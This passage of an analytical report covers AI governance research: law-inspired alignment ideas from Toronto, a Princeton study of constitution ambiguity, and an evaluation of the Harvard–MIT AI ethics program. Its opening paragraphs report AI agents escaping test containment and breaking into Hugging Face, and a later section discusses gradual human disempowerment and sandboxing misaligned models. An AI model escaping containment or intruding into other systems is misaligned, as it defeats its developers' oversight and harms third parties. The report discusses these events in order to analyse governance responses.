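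The incidents therefore narrow the disagreement over evidence, because loss of control is harder to dismiss as science fiction when investigators can read the agents' messages. They also bring the two sides closer on responsibility, since both can blame a developer that isolated its agents badly. Both sides also have reasons to support the same first remedies, such as rules for containing agents during tests, mandatory reports of escapes, and liability for the damage.

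The two sides can still draw different conclusions from the break-in. A present-harms researcher may see ordinary corporate negligence and ask for inspectors and penalties, while a catastrophic-risk researcher may see an early version of something much worse and ask for alignment research or limits on training. The break-in supports the demand for inspectors more directly, because known precautions would probably have stopped it. Those precautions might not stop a far more capable agent.

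The incidents are even less help in deciding whose injuries should take priority. Hugging Face could investigate and publicize the intrusion, and governments opened inquiries, but the older applicant in 300th place may never learn that the software scored her unfairly. A regulator that hires engineers to inspect AI companies after this year's escapes could also have them test hiring software, but it would need the legal power and enough staff to do both.

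## How law and governance research enters alignment work

The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute has moved closer to technical alignment since its founding gift in 2019. Its first director, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, stepped down at the end of 2023, and David Lie, a computer security expert, began a four-year term in July 2024, according to the university. Lie's research contributed to the processor designs behind secure enclaves. Two alignment researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, became the institute's endowed chairs the same year.

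The Schwartz Reisman Institute's biographies for its 2025 conference list all three in these posts. Lie's term runs until 2028 and the chairs' terms until 2029, so they probably still hold them. Hadfield is now at Johns Hopkins University. Grosse and Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic when Toronto appointed them, and Duvenaud still was in 2025. The institute gains people who know how a leading developer trains its models, but their employer has an interest in what the institute recommends.

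The Schwartz Reisman Institute's plan for 2025–2028 has three priorities: safe AI systems, data integrity and the social effects of technology. Neither the plan nor the appointments show whether legal scholars have changed what alignment researchers do. Particular ideas that crossed between the fields are more useful evidence of that influence.

### An instruction as an incomplete contract

A year before the institute existed, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared giving an AI system an objective with hiring a person. A complete contract would specify the worker's duties and pay in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some facts. Developers face similar limits when they write a reward function, which scores an AI system's behavior. The paper concludes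 that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

In the paper's main example, a robot that earns points only for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

The same problem arises if a manager tells an AI agent, "Cut this month's cloud bill as much as you can." Suppose the agent earns one point per dollar saved, and deleting some old files would save $3,000. The instruction doesn't mention that some of them are tax records the company must keep by law. One simple way to add the missing term would be:

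value of an action = dollars saved − (chance that others would judge it wrongful × penalty)

Deleting the files gains the agent 3,000 points, but the penalty for wrongful deletion is 20,000. If the agent estimates a 50% chance that deletion is wrongful, its expected value is 3,000 − 10,000 = −7,000 points, so the agent leaves the files alone. If it finds that the files are spare copies, the chance might fall to 1%. The expected value is then 2,800 points, and the agent deletes them. A general rule against large changes would have blocked deletion in both cases.

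Learning the manager's preferences might not help either, because she may want the tax records gone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn. They consider this a different research program from learning what individuals prefer. They don't want developers to build in one community's values, because values vary too much between communities.

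They also draw on economic research about work that is only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, the company might reward its agent less for savings, which are easy to measure, so that the agent doesn't neglect things that are harder to measure, such as whether staff can still recover lost work.

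The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open how to set the penalty and whose judgment counts when communities disagree. Today's language models have learned a great deal about social norms from text, but that solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they presumably had enough information to recognize that doing so was wrong.

### Private regulators with public goals

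Hadfield also worked on who should check AI companies. In 2019, she and Jack Clark of Anthropic released a proposal that later became *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards leave political choices to people whom voters can't remove.

Under one proposal, a government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every car company must hire one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and companies can switch between them. A regulator whose clients have too many accidents can lose its license.

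Licensed regulators that compete for companies' fees could profit from inventing better tests. But because they would depend on those fees, they might help the companies cheat. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit results and make the threat of revoking licenses credible. Governments could also limit each regulator's market share and make it easy for companies to switch regulators. Competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another, and officials might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

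Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that these safeguards fail if governments don't invest in oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise properly. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, avoids part of this problem by assuming the government can make every AI company use a regulator.

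The proposal seems least suited to the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers would be too few to support competing regulators. Yet their most detailed example is testing whether frontier models can help with biological weapons, and only a handful of companies build those models.

Results are also hard to audit when disasters are rare. Suppose a regulator that tests carefully leaves a 1% chance of an attack each year, and a careless one leaves a 2% chance. Over ten years, the careful regulator would have a 90% chance of seeing no attacks, and the careless one would still have an 82% chance. For such cases, Hadfield and Clark propose that a government expert group judge the regulators' methods. That is sensible, but it requires much of the technical skill that governments supposedly lack.

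### Losing influence without a rebellion

Alignment researchers have also taken up questions from economics and political science. Duvenaud is one of the six authors of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seizes power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
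2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harming people, and AI may be better at exploiting them.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
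6. People eventually can't command resources or affect decisions, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

About 60% of US GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. This could happen even if every AI system involved followed its instructions, so aligning each one with its developer would not prevent it.

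The best objection is that people would notice and use one institution to correct another. For instance, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. They also point out that influence can work against the public, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway lawmakers and popular culture.

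This reply shows that correction could fail, but not that it probably would. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich, though it was already a stable democracy and still taxes its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still needed their people, which AI might change, and no historical case can settle whether it will.

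*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. This may not hold, because a society in serious trouble might stop building data centers.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it first, by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex laws become. They also want tests of how strongly models can influence people emotionally, and alignment researchers could build those tests.

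### Judges for a model's constitution

Lawyers have long had to apply general rules to cases their writers did not foresee, and AI developers now face the same problem. A developer's "constitution" is a document of principles for its model. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticizes and revises its answers using these principles. A model also judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and the developer uses those judgments in training. If the principle is vague, the training may be inconsistent.

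*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this inconsistency. The team, which included Peter Henderson of Princeton and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They then had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with the rules.

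For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. This can happen even when each judge usually gives the common answer. If each departed from it just 13% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would dissent in about half of all conversations. But for two rules, on equal treatment and on desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations, compared with the 94% expected if the judges had flipped coins.

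He and colleagues tried two remedies from law. One draws on the methods courts use to read statutes, such as keeping closely to the text or considering the rule's purpose. The researchers adapted 12 of these methods and told all five judges to use the same one. They tested this on the five most disputed rules with 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, when the judges had no method. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few methods helped.

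The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature might amend an unclear law. One model judged each answer 12 times, using a different method each time. If p is the share of judgments that an answer complies, the disagreement is:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

D is 0 if all 12 judgments agree, 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. Small changes in wording reduced the average sharply:

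| Original rule, shortened | D | Revised rule, shortened | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe on them | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

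Part of the improvement probably comes from making the rules easier to satisfy. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original rule about opposing torture, but it plainly meets the revised rule against promoting torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model trained on the revised rule might stay silent where the original required it to object.

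He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. They did not train a chatbot on the revised rules to see whether it behaved more consistently. The CITP Blog summary, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, suggests that the same tools could help scholars study how statutes work in human legal systems, but that is also untested.

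The results may not carry over to newer constitutions either. Lawfare describes Anthropic's current constitution as a philosophical document that explains at length why honesty matters, while OpenAI's equivalent reads more like case law, with sample prompts and acceptable answers. Longer explanations could reduce disagreement or give judges more to disagree about. According to the legal commentary *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic's document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but courts and scholars often disagree about which uses of power are legitimate.

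Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took up these questions in autumn 2026. Harvard Law School lists a session on what law can teach about when an AI system should use its own judgment and a separate discussion of AI constitutions, both of which offer arguments rather than tests. Jonathan Zittrain of Berkman Klein and two others also gave Anthropic detailed outside comments on Claude's constitution, according to one of the three (Harvard Gazette, 2026). It is unclear which comments Anthropic accepted, or whether they changed Claude's behavior.

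### When the research itself changes

Legal ideas changed the technical work most clearly at Princeton, because researchers there quantified disagreement over a rule's meaning. Other researchers can now challenge that measure or try to improve on the results. In one version of the experiment, the Princeton researchers trained a model to rewrite rules, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original wording. Counting papers shared between the two fields would not show this influence on technical work, since a joint policy essay would count as much as a joint experiment.

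Incomplete contracting gave alignment researchers a goal but no method for reaching it. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still called its specific implications for language models "underexplored." Regulatory markets would mostly change who pays for safety tests and who judges them. So far, the idea has most clearly influenced another policy proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which names it as a major inspiration.

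The Toronto institute deserves only limited credit for these ideas. Hadfield's work on contracts came before the institute, and Duvenaud's co-authors on gradual disempowerment all worked elsewhere. A keynote at the institute's 2025 conference brought Duvenaud's argument to a wider academic audience, but that doesn't change how anyone trains or tests a model.

One of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's newer projects explores how AI could support people's long-term well-being instead of their short-term satisfaction. According to the institute, two of its research leads and a Purdue researcher have US$3.6 million over three years for the work. The project will change technical research if it produces a measure of well-being that developers can use in training. With only recommendations, developers will probably keep training models on whether users liked the last answer, because that is much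 easier to measure.

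## What an evaluation found about the Harvard–MIT AI ethics program

The consultants who evaluated the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had to follow the work of 39 organizations. Two of them, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, anchored the program from 2017 to 2022. Harvard Law School described the initiative's aim as bridging the gap between the humanities, the social sciences and computing. The initiative also paid for work at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Oxford Internet Institute, GovAI and AI Now.

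### From $27 million to $23 million

The funders promised $27 million when they announced the program, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which belongs to the founder of eBay, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation pledged $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta pledged $1 million each.

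Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the program in 2022 for the consulting firm Caribou Digital, put the amount raised at $26 million. They list the same contributions except Pallotta's, and it is unclear whether his money never arrived or they overlooked it. The program awarded about $23.3 million in grants. Running costs, such as the director's salary, may explain part of the difference.

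| Route | Awards | Total | How the program chose recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14.5 million | Settled from the start |
| Network grants | 29 | $8.1 million | Contacts of the director and the anchors |
| AI and the News Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | Open call in 2019 |

The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two. The organizers wanted to decide quickly and avoid a formal selection process. They told applicants in Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* they were not planning an open call. They eventually held one, but it distributed only 3% of the money. A researcher unknown to both the director and the anchor institutions therefore had little chance of a grant.

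Universities received 80% of the funds, and only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. Etulain and colleagues concluded that the program could have done more for diversity, given its international ambitions.

### What the evaluators counted

In August 2021, the Miami Foundation, which managed the money, hired Caribou Digital to evaluate the program. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents and held 30 interviews, 25 with grantees, three with the anchors and two with outside organizations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, but only eight answered. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the grantees' own reports and interviews.

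The evaluators credit the program with over 250 publications, but the list includes conference videos, fact sheets and more than 30 Seattle Times articles. One article is about a company that makes pizza with AI, and another is about Amazon employees bringing their parents to work. A grant had paid for a year of AI coverage at the newspaper.

Etulain and colleagues drew a random sample of 45 academic works to see whether other scholars used the research. The most cited had 985 citations. About a third had at least 100, and nearly a third had five or fewer. With a sample this small, the true share of works with at least 100 citations could plausibly be from 20% to 47%. Citations don't show whether any official or company read the work.

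Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies. Ten linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes, though they had received just 6% of the money.

Counting grantees gives the Berkman Klein Center, which received $8.3 million, the same weight as a newsroom that received $75,000. It also gives a city's ban on a technology the same weight as a revised advertising policy. The changes in government were mostly local and American. Changes at companies may be more common than the count suggests, because some grantees had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared that a company would stop cooperating if they talked.

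The program also set out to build a community of people working on AI ethics. Some interviewees thought this community clearly existed, while one survey respondent called the field "a morass." The organizers made no official effort to bring the funded projects together, and the two anchors did not keep collaborating.

The clearest success came from one of the smaller grants. A small workshop attached to machine learning conferences used about $167,000 to become an independent annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. One of its organizers said people from different disciplines often met there and went on to write papers together.

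### A bias test at Amazon

The Oxford Internet Institute received $365,000 for research on governing new technologies. Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell wrote a 2020 paper on why software can't fully automate European discrimination law. They proposed a bias test that companies and courts could both use. Amazon built the test into a product that helps customers check their AI systems, then published an article crediting the paper. The bank HSBC also adopted ideas from the research.

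The test compares a group's share of the people a system rejects with its share of the people it accepts, within comparable categories. Suppose a retailer's hiring software handles these applications:

| | Applicants | Rejected | Older people among the rejected | Older people among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager jobs | 200 | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Shop jobs | 200 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
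| All jobs | 400 | 280 | 100 (36%) | 20 (17%) |

Across all jobs, the software seems to reject older people disproportionately, because they mostly applied for the manager jobs, which were harder for anyone to get. Within each job it doesn't, so the test would report no disparity. A lawyer would still have to ask whether it was right to separate the jobs.

By the standard this report applied to academic influence on the AI Act, the link between Oxford and Amazon is documented, because Amazon named the researchers responsible for the change it made. But the researchers might have written the paper without the grant, and the evaluation doesn't show how many of Amazon's customers run the test or whether any of them treated people differently afterward.

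### An explanation from Facebook

The Media Lab's Gobo project is a much weaker case. Its researchers built a tool that let people control the algorithms that filter their social media feeds, partly to raise questions about how platforms decide what to show. In March 2019, Facebook announced a feature under the title "Why Am I Seeing This? We Have an Answer for You." The Media Lab reported this as a sign that Facebook was paying attention to these questions.

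The only evidence that Gobo influenced Facebook is the similar subject and the timing. Facebook had offered a comparable explanation for advertisements since 2014, and in 2018 it had faced intense criticism after a political firm obtained the data of more than 50 million users. It therefore had plenty of reasons to explain itself without Gobo.

Etulain and colleagues present Gobo as an example of informing a company rather than changing it, and their totals would probably be the same without it. The Media Lab had better examples, such as a 2018 dinner where it and the Berkman Klein Center advised Mark Zuckerberg on AI and content moderation before he testified to Congress. But the evaluation includes both Gobo and the Oxford paper without rating how strong the evidence is, so readers have to judge that themselves.

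### Why the program's effect remains uncertain

Self-reporting is the most obvious weakness. Grantees had reason to overstate their influence, particularly if they hoped for more money from the same foundations. One survey answer about policy victories began, "Thanks to your generous funding." The claims may still be true, and the nondisclosure agreements could have led other grantees to understate their influence.

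The evaluation also had no comparison group. Some of the ten grantees that reported policy changes were established advocacy groups or universities that would have tried to influence policy anyway. If similar groups without a grant would have changed policy just as often, the program's money made no difference to that figure.

The evaluators also had to reconstruct the program's goals, because nobody had written down at the start how the grants would lead to results. The original proposal promised prototypes, research, effects on policy and technology, new institutions and education. Almost any activity fits one of these, so it would have been hard for the program to fail.

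The Miami Foundation commissioned the evaluation together with the funders, who had chosen the anchors and had reason to want a finding that their $23 million was well spent. Etulain and colleagues still published several unwelcome findings, including weak collaboration between Harvard and MIT and university courses that no longer seemed to be running. But they left each funder to decide whether the impact was sufficient, though an outside evaluator would be best placed to judge that.

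### A better design

Etulain and colleagues recommend that future programs agree on goals and a few measures before they begin, and review the results at least twice a year. Each grantee could also name the decision it hopes to influence, who will make it, and what it would expect to see if the work had no effect.

A program could create a comparison group by holding an open call and drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. Researchers would then follow both the winners and the losers. Funders would have to give up some control, but only over the choice among those proposals.

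A lottery alone would not be enough. If funding doubled the share of groups that change a policy, from 13% to 26%, researchers would need about 145 funded groups and 145 unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but the Harvard–MIT program had only 39 grantees. Researchers also couldn't use a lottery to assess the anchors, which received 62% of the money, because there were only two of them.

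For large grants, evaluators could investigate each important claim of influence by talking to the people who made the decision. The Harvard and MIT researchers, for example, say that Massachusetts changed a criminal justice bill in line with their advice. An evaluator could compare drafts of the bill from before and after the researchers gave that advice, then ask legislative staff what prompted the change, without first mentioning Harvard or MIT. If the staff named the researchers, that would be much better evidence than the researchers' own reports.

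The funders could set aside money for all this at the start and let an independent panel hire the evaluators. They could also promise to publish the findings, whatever they are.

### Whether the program served industry

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher under Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director and one of the program's principals. Ito resigned in 2019 after his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein became public. Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept that December, that academic work on "ethical AI", which the program had done much to promote, served technology companies' effort to avoid legal restrictions.

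Ochigame writes that a government could respond to a technology such as face recognition by relying on voluntary principles, requiring technical adjustments that don't cost companies much, or restricting or banning the technology. Companies tend to support the first two options and oppose the third. Microsoft, for instance, lobbied for a Washington state law that would require tests for bias, while several cities elsewhere were passing bans. Ochigame argues that if most research is about making a product fairer, it helps companies steer discussion away from whether anyone should use the product at all.

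Ochigame's main example concerns software that estimates whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies, drafted a statement for California officials who were carrying out a law on these tools. The Media Lab was a member of the group. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the tools' problems as technical flaws. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

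Ochigame also points to the program's staff and funders. Its first director had led public policy on AI at Google, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Hoffman and the Omidyar Network had pledged 74% of the original $27 million. The Omidyar fortune also supports The Intercept, as the essay discloses. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

The program's publications provide a partial reply. A year before the dispute over the Partnership, *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) called for a more thorough investigation of the benefits and drawbacks of pretrial risk tools. The researchers say this advice changed the bill. One of them was Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist whose earlier work at Microsoft is among Ochigame's examples of corporate influence, though he believes her intentions were honest.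 Ito himself warned in MIT Media Lab's *AI isn’t a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror* that using predictions to make decisions about vulnerable people shifts power from the governed to the governing.

The program also funded criticism of "ethical AI". *Beyond Bias* (2020), a law journal article, argues that arrest data reflect where police are sent more than how much crime people commit, so removing bias from the software doesn't solve the problem. The evaluators' list of the program's publications includes a chapter by Chelsea Barabas with a very similar title.

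Ochigame could answer that he never accused every researcher of serving industry. He concedes that some of the work is useful, and he took part in the Media Lab's research on pretrial tools. He objects that the lab lent its reputation to an industry group, the Partnership on AI, whose advice contradicted that research. Access Now, a digital rights organization and one of the program's grantees, supported part of this complaint when it left the Partnership in 2020 because it had not found that the group changed its member companies' attitudes.

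The evaluation's best evidence against Ochigame is a $500,000 grant to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. The ACLU used the money to hire a policy lawyer, who worked on a public campaign against government use of face recognition. A program designed to protect companies from restrictions would be unlikely to have paid a lawyer to seek them. Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, though some of these towns might have acted anyway, since several California cities had passed bans.

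Other findings fit Ochigame's argument better. Advocacy groups received only 5% of the money. The changes grantees reported at companies were mostly adjustments to products and policies that the companies could accept without losing much business. The Oxford bias test, the program's best-documented effect on a company, is the kind of technical adjustment that Ochigame says industry prefers. Someone who wants fairer software can still regard the test as a real improvement.

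The Berkman Klein Center listed both the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Partnership on AI among the program's supporters, collaborators and friends. The program worked with people who wanted to ban a technology and with the companies that sold it, so the claim that it simply served industry is too strong. The milder claim that technology money drew most researchers toward adjustments and away from restrictions remains plausible. Researchers could test it by having readers who don't know who funded each publication sort the publications by the kind of regulation each one supports, then comparing the results with those for research that had no technology money.

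After the program ended, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), an academic collection on capital and AI ethics.

### The Berkman Klein Center in 2026

The Berkman Klein Center is marking its 30th anniversary with what it calls an emerging focus on AI and the human experience. According to its *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows*, the new fellows will study how AI changes religious authority, whether AI empathy differs from a person's, and how people can keep control when an AI negotiates for them. The center also has a tool for tracking platforms' terms and holds events on AI constitutions.

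One fellow's project is closer to technical alignment. Sam Suri, a privacy and security researcher, will work with computer scientist James Mickens on sandboxing misaligned models, which means confining them so they can't affect other systems.

In July 2026, the Berkman Klein Center launched a research initiative on AI and young people's safety. According to *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, the center plans to support teams led by Harvard faculty, with particular attention to tests and benchmarks for children's and teenagers' safety and well-being. It will also bring together researchers, companies, officials and civil society groups to discuss the findings. Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan professor who studies how to audit AI systems, will work on youth safety there as a fellow.

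The money comes from a new fund that Common Sense Media set up at the center. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. It also runs a Youth AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI products and develops standards for them. The center expects its research to inform and strengthen the institute's work.

This conflict of interest differs from the one Ochigame described because the funder publicly tests AI companies' products, but the funder still has a stake in the results. If a Harvard team found that one of the institute's tests didn't predict harm to teenagers, the team would be criticizing the organization that paid for the research. The center could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the grant, including who decides what the researchers may release. Its announcement leaves out the size of the fund and the names of any other donors.

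In Oxford's medical experiment, simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people used a chatbot. A benchmark in which software plays a lonely 14-year-old might be just as misleading. To check it, researchers would need to study actual teenagers, with their parents' consent and a plan for any participant who became distressed.

The center's announcement includes no measure of the initiative's success. The center could choose one now, such as whether companies change features that tests find unsafe and whether teenagers are better off as a result. It could also record how the products behave before the research begins.
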